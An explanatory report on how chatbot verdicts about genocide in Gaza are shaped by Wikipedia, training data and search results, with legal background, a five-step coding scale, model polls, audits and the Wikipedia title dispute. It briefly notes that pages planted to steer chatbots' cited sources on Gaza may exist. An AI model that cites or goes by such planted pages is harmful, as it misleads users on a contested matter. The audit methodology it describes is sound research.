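# How far AI answers about genocide depend on Wikipedia and retrieved web pages

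## How Wikipedia and web pages reach an AI answer about genocide

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini compose their answers from patterns in their training text and, when a search tool is active, from web pages they fetch during the conversation. Wikipedia, which volunteers write and edit, can enter an answer either way. The choice of sources can matter much more for a question about genocide than for one about the height of a mountain, because genocide is a crime defined in treaty law, and governments, lawyers and historians often disagree over whether a particular event meets the definition.

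When asked "Is Israel committing genocide in Gaza?", a chatbot may answer yes, no, or that only a court can tell. The position it takes is its verdict. That verdict may rest on the views of judges, UN investigators, academics, governments, human rights groups or reporters, or on an encyclopedia article that summarises them. These sources apply different standards. Judges ask whether the evidence against a particular defendant meets a legal threshold, a foreign minister has to consider alliances, and a historian may use a broader concept of genocide than the treaty's. "No court has found genocide in Gaza" and "most genocide scholars who have spoken call it genocide" can both be true at the same time, but an answer based on one reads very differently from an answer based on the other.

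### Intent, the disputed element

The legal definition of genocide is in Article II of the 1948 Genocide Convention, which the International Court of Justice quoted in *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime* (2024), its first order in South Africa's case against Israel. Article II lists five acts: killing members of a group; causing them serious bodily or mental harm; deliberately imposing living conditions calculated to destroy the group physically; imposing measures meant to prevent births; and forcibly moving the group's children to another group. Any of these is genocide only if the perpetrator acts "with intent to destroy, in whole or in part", a national, ethnic, racial or religious group "as such". The part must be substantial.

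In the Gaza case, there is little dispute over whether Palestinians are a protected group. The judges at the International Court of Justice observed that they appear to be one, and that the more than two million in Gaza form a substantial part of it. Neither side denies that the war has killed Palestinians in very large numbers. The Times of Israel's *Israel ‘should be concerned’ by Myanmar ICJ genocide ruling, legal experts say* gives the Gaza health ministry's figure of more than 74,000, which does not separate civilians from fighters. But large-scale killing also happens in wars without genocide, so the dispute is about intent. Israel told the court that it was defending itself after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 and trying to free hostages, and that its efforts to limit civilian harm were evidence against genocidal intent. South Africa replied that wanting to destroy Hamas does not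 rule out wanting to destroy Palestinians, and inferred an intent to destroy Palestinians from the conduct of the war and from what officials had said.

South Africa and Israel interpret the same statements differently. Defence Minister Yoav Gallant told troops on 10 October 2023, "We are fighting human animals", and referred in his next sentence to "the ISIS of Gaza". President Isaac Herzog said that Israel was operating by the rules of international law, then said that "an entire nation out there" was responsible. The judges drew attention to both statements. Israel's lawyers called South Africa's presentation of the officials' remarks "misleading at best".

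The International Court of Justice requires "fully conclusive" evidence of genocidal intent, and it infers intent from conduct only when that is the "only reasonable inference". On 19 November 2026 it found for the first time that a defendant state had committed genocide, ruling by nine votes to six against Myanmar over its treatment of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, in 2017. Myanmar had argued that it was fighting an insurgency. Mail & Guardian's *ICJ finds Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya in historic ruling* (2026) reports that the majority kept the old test but explained that genocidal intent can coexist with other aims. Human Rights Watch's *World Court Finds Myanmar Committed Rohingya Genocide* (2026) notes that the judges also rejected forced displacement as a reasonable explanation of Myanmar's conduct. That is relevant to Gaza, where the historian Mark Levene and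 others have called Israel's actions ethnic cleansing at the very least.

How the majority reached its inference is disputed. Akin's *ICJ Renders Historic Judgment In The Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026), a law firm's account, lists the factors the judges weighed together, including long-standing discrimination, military-sponsored hate speech, the selective targeting of villages, sexual violence and attacks on children. The dissenters thought that combining context in this way had weakened the threshold and had not ruled out other reasonable explanations.

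An AI answer that presents the Myanmar genocide judgment as a ruling on Gaza is wrong, because the judgment contains no finding about Israel. Lawyers disagree about how it will affect the Gaza case. Yuval Shany of the Hebrew University, in Cyprus Mail's *Myanmar genocide judgment may bolster Gaza case against Israel* (2026), thinks it gives South Africa more ways to argue its case. Mann (2026), in *After Myanmar*, agrees that it makes the legal case considerably stronger, but suspects that it may also make the court more cautious when it rules on Israel. The facts of the two cases also differ. The Times of Israel contrasts Hamas, which has tens of thousands of armed fighters, with a Rohingya militia that attacked with fewer than 100 firearms.

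A court can also find that an event was genocide without finding that a particular state committed it, so "Was Srebrenica a genocide?" and "Did Serbia commit genocide?" have different answers. In 2007 the court held that the Bosnian Serb army had committed genocide at Srebrenica. Akin recounts that it did not attribute the killings to Serbia and faulted Serbia only for failing to prevent the genocide and to cooperate in punishing it.

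Some participants want to change the intent requirement itself. JNS's *International Court of Justice extends timeline in South Africa’s genocide case* reports that Ireland urged the court to accept intent where "a reasonable person would have foreseen" genocide as the likely result of a state's actions. The Holocaust scholar Shmuel Lederman supports a similar change, from requiring proof of purpose to requiring proof of knowledge. Such a standard would require much less evidence about what Israeli leaders wanted.

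### What courts, UN bodies, scholars and governments have said

People often misquote the International Court of Justice's order of 26 January 2024 as finding genocide plausible. The court found that "at least some of the rights claimed by South Africa" were plausible, including the right of Palestinians in Gaza to protection from acts of genocide. It wrote that it did not have to ascertain at that stage whether Israel had violated the Genocide Convention, which only a judgment on the merits could settle. The order nonetheless binds Israel to take all measures within its power to prevent genocidal acts, to punish incitement and to enable aid. The court issued two further orders, on 28 March and 24 May 2024. In August 2026, South Africa told the court that Israel had complied with none of the orders, according to Gungor (2026), in *South Africa accuses Israel of defying UN court’s orders*.

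A final judgment is years away. Israel filed its written defence on 12 March 2026, according to The Citizen's *ICJ sets new deadlines for SA-Israel genocide in Gaza case*. Israel also objects to the court's jurisdiction. South Africa must reply by 22 November 2027 and Israel has until 22 May 2029 to respond, according to the South African Presidency's *Presidency notes ICJ order of 21 May 2026*. The court has scheduled no hearing on the merits. The two governments describe this timetable differently online, so a chatbot that retrieves only one of their pages gets only one side's account. Israel's Foreign Ministry presented South Africa's request for 18 months as a sign that the case was collapsing, while the South African Presidency pointed out that every earlier case under the Convention had a second round of pleadings.

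In September 2025 a commission of inquiry set up by the UN Human Rights Council went further than the judges, concluding that Israel had committed genocide in Gaza. It found that Israel had committed four of the five listed acts, all but the transfer of children, and that genocidal intent was the only reasonable inference. The commission consists of independent experts, and its report is neither a court judgment nor a decision of the UN's member states, so the shorthand "the UN says" can mislead.

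The International Association of Genocide Scholars passed a resolution on 31 August 2025 stating that Israel's policies and actions in Gaza meet the legal definition of genocide. Its president, Melanie O'Brien, called this a "definitive statement from experts in the field of genocide studies". Critics answered that only 129 of about 500 members had voted and that the leadership had refused the usual open discussion. The association replied that such turnout is normal for its resolutions. The vote is good evidence of what the participating members think, but much weaker evidence of what the whole field thinks. Individual scholars who changed their minds in public are better support for a claim of broad agreement. Omer Bartov, a historian of the Holocaust, warned of genocidal intent in 2023 and later concluded that genocide was taking place. Lederman wrote in January 2024 of "genocidal violence"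 rather than genocide, but has since used the word "genocide".

Other scholars, including the historians Norman Goda and Jeffrey Herf, deny that Israel is committing genocide. Five Holocaust scholars who answered Bartov's early warning condemned the statements of some Israeli officials but did not accept them as evidence of genocidal intent, and Tal Bruttmann thought it was wrong to infer intent from devastation. Several of these objections date from the first months of the war, and many of the early objectors have not returned to the subject, so an answer that quotes these objections should say when they were made.

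Amnesty International concluded in December 2024 that Israel was committing genocide, and the Israeli human rights groups B'Tselem and Physicians for Human Rights Israel reached the same conclusion in July 2025. Human Rights Watch found in December 2024 that Israel had committed extermination and "acts of genocide" by denying water to Gaza, but left open whether it had the intent required for the full crime of genocide.

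Governments are divided in other ways. The lower house of Ireland's parliament passed a non-binding motion in November 2024 stating that "genocide is being perpetrated before our eyes by Israel in Gaza". Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said in September 2025 that he considered Israel's actions disproportionate but not genocide. Portugal's foreign minister, Paulo Rangel, thought it very unfair to say that Israel intends to eliminate the Palestinian people. France, Australia, Norway and the Netherlands leave it to the courts to decide whether it is genocide. Positions also change with elections. Colombia withdrew from South Africa's case in September 2026 under President Abelardo de la Espriella.

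These authorities rely on one another's work. In January 2024 the judges took their figures on Gaza from UN agencies, and in the Myanmar case they adopted conclusions from UN fact-finding reports, according to Cyprus Mail. Navi Pillay, who chaired the commission of inquiry on Gaza when it reported, sat as an ad hoc judge in the Myanmar case and voted with the majority. Critics of the judgment object to its reliance on UN commissions and on reports by campaigning organisations. Whether or not the objection is fair, five bodies that use the same word have not necessarily investigated separately.

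### Three routes from Wikipedia to an answer

Wikipedia summarizes all of this in a few paragraphs, in an article that has been titled "Gaza genocide" since its editors renamed it in 2024. The wording can reach a chatbot's answer by three routes, which apply to questions of any kind. Researchers have run few direct experiments on genocide labels.

Training is the oldest route. A company adjusts a model's internal numbers until it can predict each next word well in an enormous body of text, called the training data. The model retains mostly associations, with no dependable record of where each came from. If the words "Gaza" and "genocide" appear together in an encyclopedia article and in thousands of news stories, the model learns the association from all of them combined.

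Training data also contains little or nothing from after a certain date, the knowledge cut-off, so a model has little or no information of its own about later events. A model with a cut-off in the spring of 2025 could have been trained on the renamed article, but not on the scholars' resolution of that August or the commission's report of September. If asked without search whether the International Court of Justice has ever held a state responsible for committing genocide, it would probably answer no, which was correct until 19 November 2026.

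A chatbot with search can fill such gaps. While answering, it finds and ranks web pages in several stages, then bases its answer partly on them. If it retrieves a Wikipedia article, it gets that day's version, so two people who ask the same question a week apart may get answers based on different versions.

Wikipedia's influence is harder to see when other sites copy or paraphrase it. Its licence lets anyone republish its text, and many websites do. Journalists, students and bloggers also consult it and write up what they find in their own words. These pages then enter training data and search results under other names. Blocking Wikipedia's address in a search therefore removes only part of its influence, and counting links to Wikipedia tends to miss the rest.

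After the initial training, companies train their models further on people's ratings of sample answers or on written principles for good behaviour. This stage can teach a model to present both sides of a political dispute, or to avoid a flat yes or no, without removing what it learned earlier. Two models trained on the same Wikipedia article could therefore give different replies, one taking a position and the other referring the user to the court in The Hague. A guarded reply is poor evidence that Wikipedia had no effect, because the caution may come entirely from this later stage.

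### Hidden authority behind visible links

Many chatbots with search show links, called citations, beside their sentences. Users can follow a citation to check whether the page supports a claim, but the citation does not prove that the chatbot got the claim from that page.

Suppose an answer states that genocide scholars agree on Gaza and links to a newspaper report about the August 2025 resolution. The report is based on a ballot of 129 people. The word "agree" may come from associations formed in training, from a Wikipedia page that the chatbot fetched but did not link, or from a reporter who had read Wikipedia. Each of these would be a hidden authority, a source that shapes the answer without being shown to the user as its basis. Links can also overstate Wikipedia's influence, as when an answer links to Wikipedia but the model would have given the same verdict from years of court reporting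 in its training data.

Inspecting links is therefore only one part of tracing a verdict. An investigator first has to record the exact question and repeat it often enough to tell a consistent verdict from a chance one. The next step is to examine the Wikipedia article, including the wording of its title and opening sentence and which editors decided on it. The investigator then has to test training and search separately, because either alone can produce the same sentence, and check the links that chatbots give on Gaza for planted pages. After that, the investigator can ask whether Wikipedia and the model agree because one repeats the other or because both follow the same courts and scholars. The explanation affects how far a reader should trust the verdict and how much of it anyone can fairly credit to Wikipedia.

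## Recording what a model says: question, scale and repeated runs

A chatbot asked about genocide in Gaza can answer yes and then qualify that answer for four paragraphs. To compare such an answer with a Wikipedia article, an investigator has to reduce both to a verdict using the same rule. The investigator also has to record how the answer was produced, including the question and the model version, because changing either can change the verdict even when the sources stay the same.

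### A five-step scale

Five steps cover most answers, running from rejection of the word "genocide" to plain assertion of it:

1. Denies genocide: the model states that the event was not genocide.
2. Takes no position: the model declines to answer, or calls the question open and leaves it there.
3. Reports others' views only: the model names people or bodies that have reached a verdict and adds none of its own.
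4. Calls it likely or legally plausible: the model itself judges the charge credible or probable, without asserting it.
5. States it as fact in its own voice: the model calls the event genocide without saying who holds that view.

The coder first looks for the strongest claim that the model makes in its own words and does not later withdraw. Steps 2 and 3 apply only to answers with no such claim.

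The Washington Free Beacon, an American conservative news site, quotes ChatGPT as answering that "the evidence is strong and increases over time" and that there is "serious cause to believe that genocide could be occurring", though no court has ruled. This answer gives ChatGPT's own assessment without asserting that genocide is occurring, so it belongs at step 4.

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, is harder to code. TRT World's *xAI’s Grok temporarily suspended over comments on Gaza genocide* reports that the social network X briefly suspended Grok's account, and that Grok afterwards said it had stated that "Israel and the US are committing genocide in Gaza". That statement is step 5, but a careful investigator would look for the original post, because the quotation comes from Grok's later account and Musk replied that Grok did not know why it had been suspended. Asked again after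 the suspension, Grok answered, "War crimes likely, but not proven genocide. Debate persists". This points to step 2, because "not proven" is weaker than "not genocide". But Grok also described Israel's conduct as "lacking clear intent", and genocide requires intent, so another coder could reasonably choose step 1.

Disagreements like this are the reason to have two people code the same answers independently. *High-Risk Memories?* (2026), an audit of chatbot answers about Second World War atrocities in Ukraine, is a good example. The researchers put 74 prompts to ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Google Bard in three languages, and opened a new chat for each prompt so that earlier answers could not affect later ones. Two coders then compared the answers with prepared baselines. Both coded a quarter of the answers, and their agreement on those averaged 0.93 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect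 agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

The step numbers are labels, so they should not be averaged. A model that denies genocide in half its runs and asserts it in the other half would average 3, the code for reporting other people's views, even though it did not do that in any run. Reporting the number of runs at each step avoids this problem.

### How the question changes the verdict

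Two informal public polls ask AI models a question that allows only yes or no. Opper's *Is Israel committing genocide in Gaza?* has six models vote and explain their votes. In Opper's *Is Isreal committing a genocide on Palestinians* (misspelling in the original), four models answer in their own words. Each poll shows only one answer per model, so readers cannot tell whether a model gives that verdict consistently or gave it by chance. The table compares the opening of each answer with the step that the full answer supports.

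| Model | Format | Vote or opening | Verdict in the full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Yes/no | No | Denies genocide |
| Kimi K2.5 | Yes/no | No | Takes no position |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes/no | No | Takes no position |
| GPT-5.4 | Yes/no | Yes | Likely or plausible |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes/no | Yes | Likely or plausible |
| Sonar Pro | Yes/no | Yes | Likely or plausible |
| Grok 4.20 | Open | "No" | Denies genocide |
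| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Open | "deeply contested" | Takes no position |
| GPT-5.5 | Open | "serious and credible case" | Likely or plausible |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Open | "Yes" | Likely or plausible |

The yes/no poll is headed "Majority — No", although the vote was three to three. Only one of the three "No" answers, Grok's, actually denied genocide. Gemini 3.1 Pro called its "No" a "technical placeholder" that the format required, and Kimi K2.5 argued that nobody should classify the war before the International Court of Justice has ruled. Some of the codes for the "Yes" answers are also debatable. Claude Opus 4.6 found the evidence substantial enough "to support the conclusion that genocide is being committed", which a stricter coder might put at step 5.

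Gemini 3.1 Pro is the only model in both polls. Its position hardly changed, though it no longer said "No" once the format stopped requiring a yes-or-no answer. OpenAI's models appear to have softened from "Yes" to "may amount to genocide", but the model version, the format and the wording of the question all changed between the polls, so we can't tell which change was responsible.

A verdict can also rest on a misstatement of what an authority found. Claude Opus 4.7 listed Human Rights Watch among the bodies that had found genocide, although Human Rights Watch left the question of intent open. GPT-5.4, which answered yes, and Grok 4.1 Fast, which answered no, both described the International Court of Justice as having found a plausible risk of genocide, a common misreading of its January 2024 order. The record therefore needs a separate entry for which authorities a model names and whether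 it describes them correctly. Such errors can later help show where an answer came from.

A model asked to answer yes or no may still give another answer or refuse. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism* (2025) had models label social media posts as antisemitic or not, which is a different task from answering questions about genocide. Gemma 12B failed to give a valid label for about 15% of posts, sometimes answering "Ambiguous" or refusing. The style of the prompt changed how often this happened. Leaving such answers out of the results overstates how often a model gives a definite answer.

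Some questions presuppose the verdict. "Is it genocide?" asks for a judgement, while "What is the Gaza genocide?" assumes one and asks for a description. In *Echoes of Power*, Pacheco, Cavalini and Comarela (2025) asked ChatGPT and DeepSeek, "Who caused the Armenian genocide?" Both blamed the Ottoman Empire under the Committee of Union and Progress, and neither questioned the word "genocide". When asked whether "a Chinese virus" had caused the 2020 pandemic, however, both replied that the phrase was misleading. Since both models can object to a loaded term, their acceptance of "genocide" is some evidence, though weak, of what they would answer if asked whether the killings were genocide.

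The problem matters more for Gaza because "Gaza genocide" is also the title of the Wikipedia article. If a user types the phrase and the model repeats it, the repetition isn't evidence that Wikipedia influenced the answer. A neutral question, such as "What has happened in Gaza since October 2023?", lets the model use the word "genocide" or leave it out.

### Search, version and chance

Search can change an answer by supplying newer facts. In the yes/no poll, Sonar Pro used search results and gave a death toll of at least 71,000, while Grok 4.1 Fast gave "over 40,000". In the open poll, Claude Opus 4.7 gave "over 45,000". An outdated figure suggests that a model is relying on older training data, though it could also have found an old page.

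In late 2023 the GDELT Project, which monitors news around the world, repeatedly asked four chatbots whether Israel had committed war crimes in Gaza, a question about the war rather than genocide. Bing, which had search, reported accusations against Israel in all three answers and opened two of them with "credible allegations". Bard refused to answer. Claude, which did not have search, offered no view in one answer and set out the accusations alongside Israel's defence in the other two. This comparison can't isolate the effect of search, because Bing and Claude also came from different companies with different rules for sensitive topics. A fair test would be to ask the same model the same question with search on and then off.

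A model's answers can also depend on how researchers reach it. They often use an API, which lets software send questions directly to a model, while most people use an app or a website. When Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, found chatbots repeating false claims about wars and other news, Google objected that the test had used outdated Gemini models and had not reached them the way most people do. Google said that answers on the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims.

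DeepSeek's website can hide what its model produces. Pacheco and colleagues saw it begin some answers and then replace them with a message suggesting another subject. It refused six of their 50 questions this way, including one on Taiwan. It answered "Are the Uyghurs suffering a quiet genocide?" but did not rate how far its answer differed from ChatGPT's, apparently because ChatGPT's answer set off the filter. Someone who tested only through the website could mistake the company's filter for the model's answer.

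Companies also place standing instructions, called a system prompt, ahead of the user's message. Users usually cannot see these instructions, which can direct a model to stay neutral or to look for particular kinds of source. Grok's verdict may have changed after its suspension because of a new system prompt, an updated model or the randomness in how models choose words, and two posts are not enough to tell which. The user's location may also matter. Ynet's *Ask ChatGPT about Israel* reports that ChatGPT framed Israel differently for users in different countries. A useful record therefore includes the date, product, version, search setting, language and country, along with the exact question and the full answer.

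Repeated runs show how much a model's verdict varies by chance. If a model gives the same verdict in all *n* runs, and the runs are independent, the 95% upper limit on its rate of other verdicts is the value of *p* for which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. After three identical verdicts the limit is 63%, so the model might still give other verdicts most of the time. After twenty, the limit is about 14%. Repeating the question on another day also helps, because twenty runs in one hour would miss an update made the following week.

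### What the research audits measured

Ulloa, Zucker and colleagues (2025) carried out the audit closest to the question of genocide labels, *From prosthetic memory to prosthetic denial*. They tested whether five models would go along with common denialist claims about the Holodomor (the famine of 1932–33 in Soviet Ukraine), the Holocaust, the Cambodian genocide and the genocide against the Tutsi in Rwanda. They wrote nine questions about each event and asked them in English and in one other language. The models had to answer yes or no and justify their answer. Of 370 answers, 37 (10%) differed from the one the researchers expected.

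Cambodia accounted for 20 of the 37. Khmer prompts produced 18 of these, about a third of the 55 Khmer answers, and English prompts produced 2 out of 45. Some models blamed Vietnam for the genocide or described the Khmer Rouge leaders as patriots. Mixtral, a French model, could barely handle Khmer, and one of its answers was just "Angkor Wat", so part of the error rate reflects poor language skills and has little to do with denial.

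Only one of the nine questions about each event asked whether "genocide" was the right word, and some of the answers are hard to score. In German, Llama rejected the word for the killing of Jews in Europe "in 1930–1950" because the dates were wrong. In Khmer, Claude answered that the word was "not entirely correct" for the Khmer Rouge killings because they did not target an ethnic group. The researchers counted this as an error, and the answer does overlook the Cambodian tribunal's finding of genocide against the Vietnamese and Cham minorities. But they also note that most of the victims were ethnic Khmers, whose deaths the tribunal did not treat as genocide. Their table of expected answers gives "No" for whether the Khmer Rouge committed genocide against the Vietnamese, which contradicts the tribunal and is probably a misprint. Researchers who score verdicts as right or wrong need to cite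 an authority for each expected answer.

When Ulloa and colleagues repeated the audit after four months, 96.2% of the yes/no answers were the same. This suggests that models answer consistently when a question has a well-established answer, but it is much weaker evidence that they do so about Gaza, where experts still disagree. The audited models also date from 2024.

Pacheco and colleagues measured how far ChatGPT and DeepSeek agreed with each other. They asked each model 50 questions about world politics in English, once each, through the free websites. They used software to compare the wording of the answers and had the two models rate the disagreement from 1 to 5. The models had also been asked to predict how far American and Chinese views would diverge, and the answers differed less than they had predicted. The two measures did not always match. On Russia's war in Ukraine, the software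 found the wording quite different, but the models rated the disagreement as low. Neither measure can replace reading an answer for its verdict. The questions included "Is Israel committing genocide in Gaza?", but each model answered it only once, so the study cannot show whether the answers would change if the question were repeated.

*Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models judge the same conduct differently depending on who is responsible. In one invented scenario, Russia bombs an apartment building and kills Ukrainian civilians; a second version swaps the two countries. Seven models with publicly available weights answered 5,600 such pairs. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored the difference in treatment within each pair from 0 to 15, based on wording, severity, argument, legal standards and blame. All seven treated countries in conflict or tension less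 evenly than invented countries or peaceful neighbours, by 0.50 to 2.11 points.

Abboud and colleagues also kept the countries the same and reworded only the opening line, to "Please consider the following scenario". Answers on the conflict scenarios still differed by an average of 2.54 points, compared with 3.78 when they swapped the countries. A trivial edit to the prompt therefore produced a difference about two thirds as large as the apparent bias. Differently worded questions about Gaza are likely to get somewhat different answers even without a political reason.

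Israel and Palestine were among the least evenly treated pairs, with an average score of 4.85, but the direction of the bias is unclear. When answers favoured one side, they favoured Israel 58% of the time, but the result was Palestine when the judge was asked in a different way which side was favoured. In a smaller sample, hiding the countries' names from the judge reduced the share favouring Israel from 69% to 36%. The results also do not show how these models label the actual war, because the scenarios are set in the future and only 6 of the 61 templates concern genocide.

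None of these three studies isolates Wikipedia's effect on the answers. Ulloa and colleagues suspect that scarce training data explains the Khmer results, since they estimate that Khmer makes up 0.12% of web content and English about 20%. But the models did about as well in Ukrainian as in English, although Ukrainian makes up only 0.44%. Pacheco and colleagues suggest that shared training data may explain why ChatGPT and DeepSeek used such similar words about Armenia. Neither study tested its explanation by changing the training data or removing a source. Abboud and colleagues varied the countries but not the models' sources.

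### Complaints of denial and of accusation

*A Critical Analysis of Value Misalignment in Contemporary LLMs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI models are biased towards denying genocide. Its main evidence is a pair of questions, one about the Holocaust and one about Israel's treatment of Palestinians. The quoted answer to the first is a firm yes, while the quoted answer to the second is that this is "a complex legal and political question". The essay doesn't name the models or give the number of runs. It proposes a second experiment, with identical evidence for different conflicts, but only predicts the result. It gives no evidence for its claim that companies deliberately program denial.

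The quoted answer on Palestinians takes no position, so it is not a denial on the five-step scale. The essay's real argument is that refusing to judge is a moral failure when the evidence is strong. That argument depends on the evidence on Gaza being as conclusive as the evidence on the Holocaust, which is disputed. One commenter objected that many people would also answer "It's complicated". A better comparison than the Holocaust would be another event on which no international court has ruled, such as China's treatment of the Uyghurs.

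The Washington Free Beacon makes the opposite complaint, that chatbots accuse Israel too readily, and suspects this is because they rely on outlets such as Al Jazeera. The ChatGPT answer it quotes does lean towards accusation, but a few quoted answers cannot show how often ChatGPT does this. An answer at step 4 is also evidence of bias only if the charge is poorly supported.

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, ran a much larger test. It asked each of four models 8,600 questions, according to Jewish News' *Leading AI tools show antisemitic and anti-Israel bias, ADL finds*, and Meta's Llama did worst, according to The Algemeiner's *AI Language Models Promote Antisemitism and Anti-Israel Bias, ADL Warns*. The models used a scale from agreement to disagreement to rate statements about Jews and Israel in general. Some of these statements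 were conspiracy theories that have nothing to do with Gaza, so a poor overall score does not show that a model is too quick to call the war genocide.

The ADL also found that models refused questions about Israel more often than questions on other subjects, which the Israeli site Madan describes as a troubling inconsistency. The LessWrong essay treats similar reluctance as genocide denial. Critics on both sides can count a non-answer as bias, in opposite directions. Recording "takes no position" separately from "denies genocide" lets readers see when this happens.

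## What Wikipedia's title and opening sentence assert, and who decided them

The title of the English Wikipedia article "Gaza genocide" names its subject, and the opening sentence calls Israel's conduct genocide in Wikipedia's own voice. Further down, the article attributes many claims to named people and bodies. Editors settled the title in July 2024, when the opening sentence still only reported accusations, and later changed that sentence to call the conduct genocide in Wikipedia's own voice. Critics often conflate the title, the opening sentence and the attributed claims.

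### The rules for titles

If Wikipedia's editors disagree about an article's title, they can hold a formal discussion called a requested move. Editors argue for one of the proposed titles, and a closer who took no part in the discussion judges whether there is a consensus. The closer considers how many people support each title and how well their arguments are grounded in Wikipedia's policies and in sources. A comment that only denies or affirms the genocide should therefore count for little.

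Wikipedia's article titles policy, as of April 2024, distinguishes names from descriptions. If a significant majority of reliable English-language sources call a subject by one name, editors generally use that name as the title, even if it contains a loaded word. "Boston Massacre" is acceptable for this reason. If a subject has no such name, editors must write a neutral description.

It therefore mattered whether "Gaza genocide" was already a name in mid-2024. If it was, its widespread use could outweigh objections to the word "genocide". If it was only a description, editors had to show that the word was neutral even though the International Court of Justice had not yet decided the case.

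Under the policy, editors should also normally keep the word "allegation" out of descriptive titles, because it can suggest that a claim has little proof behind it. But the policy allows the word for accusations of illegality that reliable sources discuss as accusations, even if no court has ruled on them. The article's old title, "Allegations of genocide in the 2023 Israeli attack on Gaza", fits this exception, so the policy did not require editors to drop the word "allegations".

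### The rename of July 2024

Editors opened the request to rename the article on 3 May 2024. The old title tied the subject to 2023, but the war had continued into 2024. Jewish Journal's *Wikipedia Editors Title Article “Gaza Genocide”* (2024) lists the three options as "Gaza genocide question", "Gaza genocide accusation" and "Gaza genocide".

Supporters of "Gaza genocide" argued that reliable sources used the term most often and that scholars agreed with it. They compiled a survey of expert opinion and cited articles in the *Journal of Genocide Research*, a Holocaust historian who saw a consensus among genocide scholars, and a professor who saw one among human rights lawyers. They also cited a Brookings poll of Middle East scholars, in which a third called Israel's actions genocide and 41% chose "major war crimes akin to genocide". The poll is poor evidence of a consensus, since most respondents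 did not choose "genocide" and they specialised in the Middle East rather than in genocide or international law.

Opponents pointed to the scholars who rejected the charge. They argued that a title stating genocide as fact would break the neutrality rule, and that "question" or "accusation" better suited an article about a dispute. One editor later told Jewish Journal that "whoever has the numbers decides what the scholarly consensus is", because the side with more people searching will find more sources. This is a reasonable worry about any survey that volunteers compile during an argument. The policy on common names also requires counting sources that use "Gaza genocide" as a name, whereas a survey of expert opinion mostly counts scholars who believe that Israel is committing genocide.

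Joe Roe, a computational archaeologist at the University of Bern, closed the discussion in July. He counted roughly 32 editors for "Gaza genocide", 26 for "Gaza genocide accusation" and 23 for "Gaza genocide question". Some editors had backed more than one title, so these counts overlap. When another editor questioned the result, Roe put the split at about 31 to 27 in favour of "Gaza genocide" over the other two combined. He gave less weight to the alternatives because, in his view, a fair number of their supporters had ignored policy and just denied that there was a genocide. He also judged that the case for "Gaza genocide" had stronger sources and that opponents had not convincingly rebutted it.

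Roe called this a "rough consensus", but his reasoning was incomplete. He found no agreement on which title the neutrality rule favoured. The policy allowed an exception to that rule if "Gaza genocide" was already the common name, meaning that a significant majority of sources used it. Roe wrote only that the phrase reflected the wording of available sources, which is a weaker claim. An editor who had moderated discussions of the conflict thought the decision was reasonable given the numbers and the sources, but doubted that it had improved Wikipedia. Another challenge to the decision began on 22 July, but the title did not change.

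Some supporters also argued that a title does not assert anything. Wikipedia has articles called "Extraterrestrial life" and "Birds Aren't Real" without claiming that aliens exist or that birds are not real. Roe described the disagreement as one between mentioning a phrase and using it. On the supporters' view, the title only mentions "Gaza genocide" as the phrase the article discusses. This defence was plausible in July 2024, because the first sentence then reported only that experts, governments, UN agencies and non-governmental organisations had accused Israel of genocide.

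Some press reports missed this difference. Ynetnews' *Amid Gaza war, Wikipedia editors conclude Israel guilty of genocide* reported that the editors now considered the matter a settled fact. The Algemeiner's *Wikipedia Editors Vote to Accuse Israel of Genocide* (2024) had a similar headline but quoted the attributed wording. The editors had voted on an article's title, and many on the winning side had argued that choosing a title did not settle the facts.

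Critics had a better case about another article, "Allegations of genocide in the 2023 Hamas-led attack on Israel", which kept the word "allegations". One editor told Jewish Journal that "double standard" did not begin to describe the difference in titles. The editor with moderating experience replied that the titles could fairly differ if academic sources call Israel's conduct genocide but do not say the same of the Hamas attack. That answer works if someone surveys the sources on both events in the same way, but the proposal to rename the Hamas article had stalled after a brief discussion. Under the titles policy, consistency between titles is a goal that editors may set aside, so the policy doesn't settle the dispute either.

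In November 2024, editors added Gaza to Wikipedia's "List of genocides". The distinction between mentioning a phrase and using it is much less useful here, because a list of genocides classifies events. Adding Gaza implies that the war belongs in the category, whatever caveats the entry contains.

### From accusation to own-voice statement

Under Wikipedia's neutrality policy, editors should not state seriously contested claims as fact or present established facts as opinions, and they should give each view weight according to its standing in reliable sources. The dispute over the opening sentence is about which of these rules applies to Gaza. If the genocide charge is seriously contested, the sentence should attribute it, but if the remaining dissent is marginal among the best sources, attribution would make an established finding look like one opinion among many.

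Editors went from attributing the claim of genocide to asserting it sometime between the summer of 2024 and the autumn of 2025. The table uses the five-step scale for chatbot answers to rate versions of the article's opening sentence, including an alternative that Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales proposed.

| Date | Opening sentence | Step on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Experts, governments, UN agencies and others have accused Israel of genocide | 3: reports others' views only |
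| November 2025 | "the ongoing, intentional, and systematic destruction of the Palestinian people" in Gaza | 5: states it as fact |
| Wales's proposal, November 2025 | Governments, NGOs and legal bodies have "described or rejected" Israel's actions as genocide | 3: reports others' views only |
| Late 2026 | Same core wording as in November 2025 | 5: states it as fact |

The title was the same in all four rows, so an investigator who knew only that a model had seen an article called "Gaza genocide" could not tell whether the article reported accusations, as it did in August 2024, or gave a verdict, as it did in late 2025.

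Besides applying the label, the later sentence calls the destruction "intentional", the main point in dispute, and names Israel as responsible. A box beside the text lists "Genocide" as the first type of attack and the State of Israel as the perpetrator, again without attribution.

Smaller choices of wording also imply that the finding of genocide is correct. In late 2026 the introduction stated that UN bodies, scholars and human rights groups had "recognized" the genocide. That verb implies that the genocide is real, whereas "concluded" would only report their finding. Israel's denial came in the fourth and last paragraph of the introduction, where the words "do not constitute genocide" linked to an article called "Gaza genocide denial". The same paragraph described an "increasing consensus" among genocide and international law scholars, as well as disagreement from some academics and countries.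 Someone who reads only the first sentence of the introduction therefore does not learn that there is a dispute.

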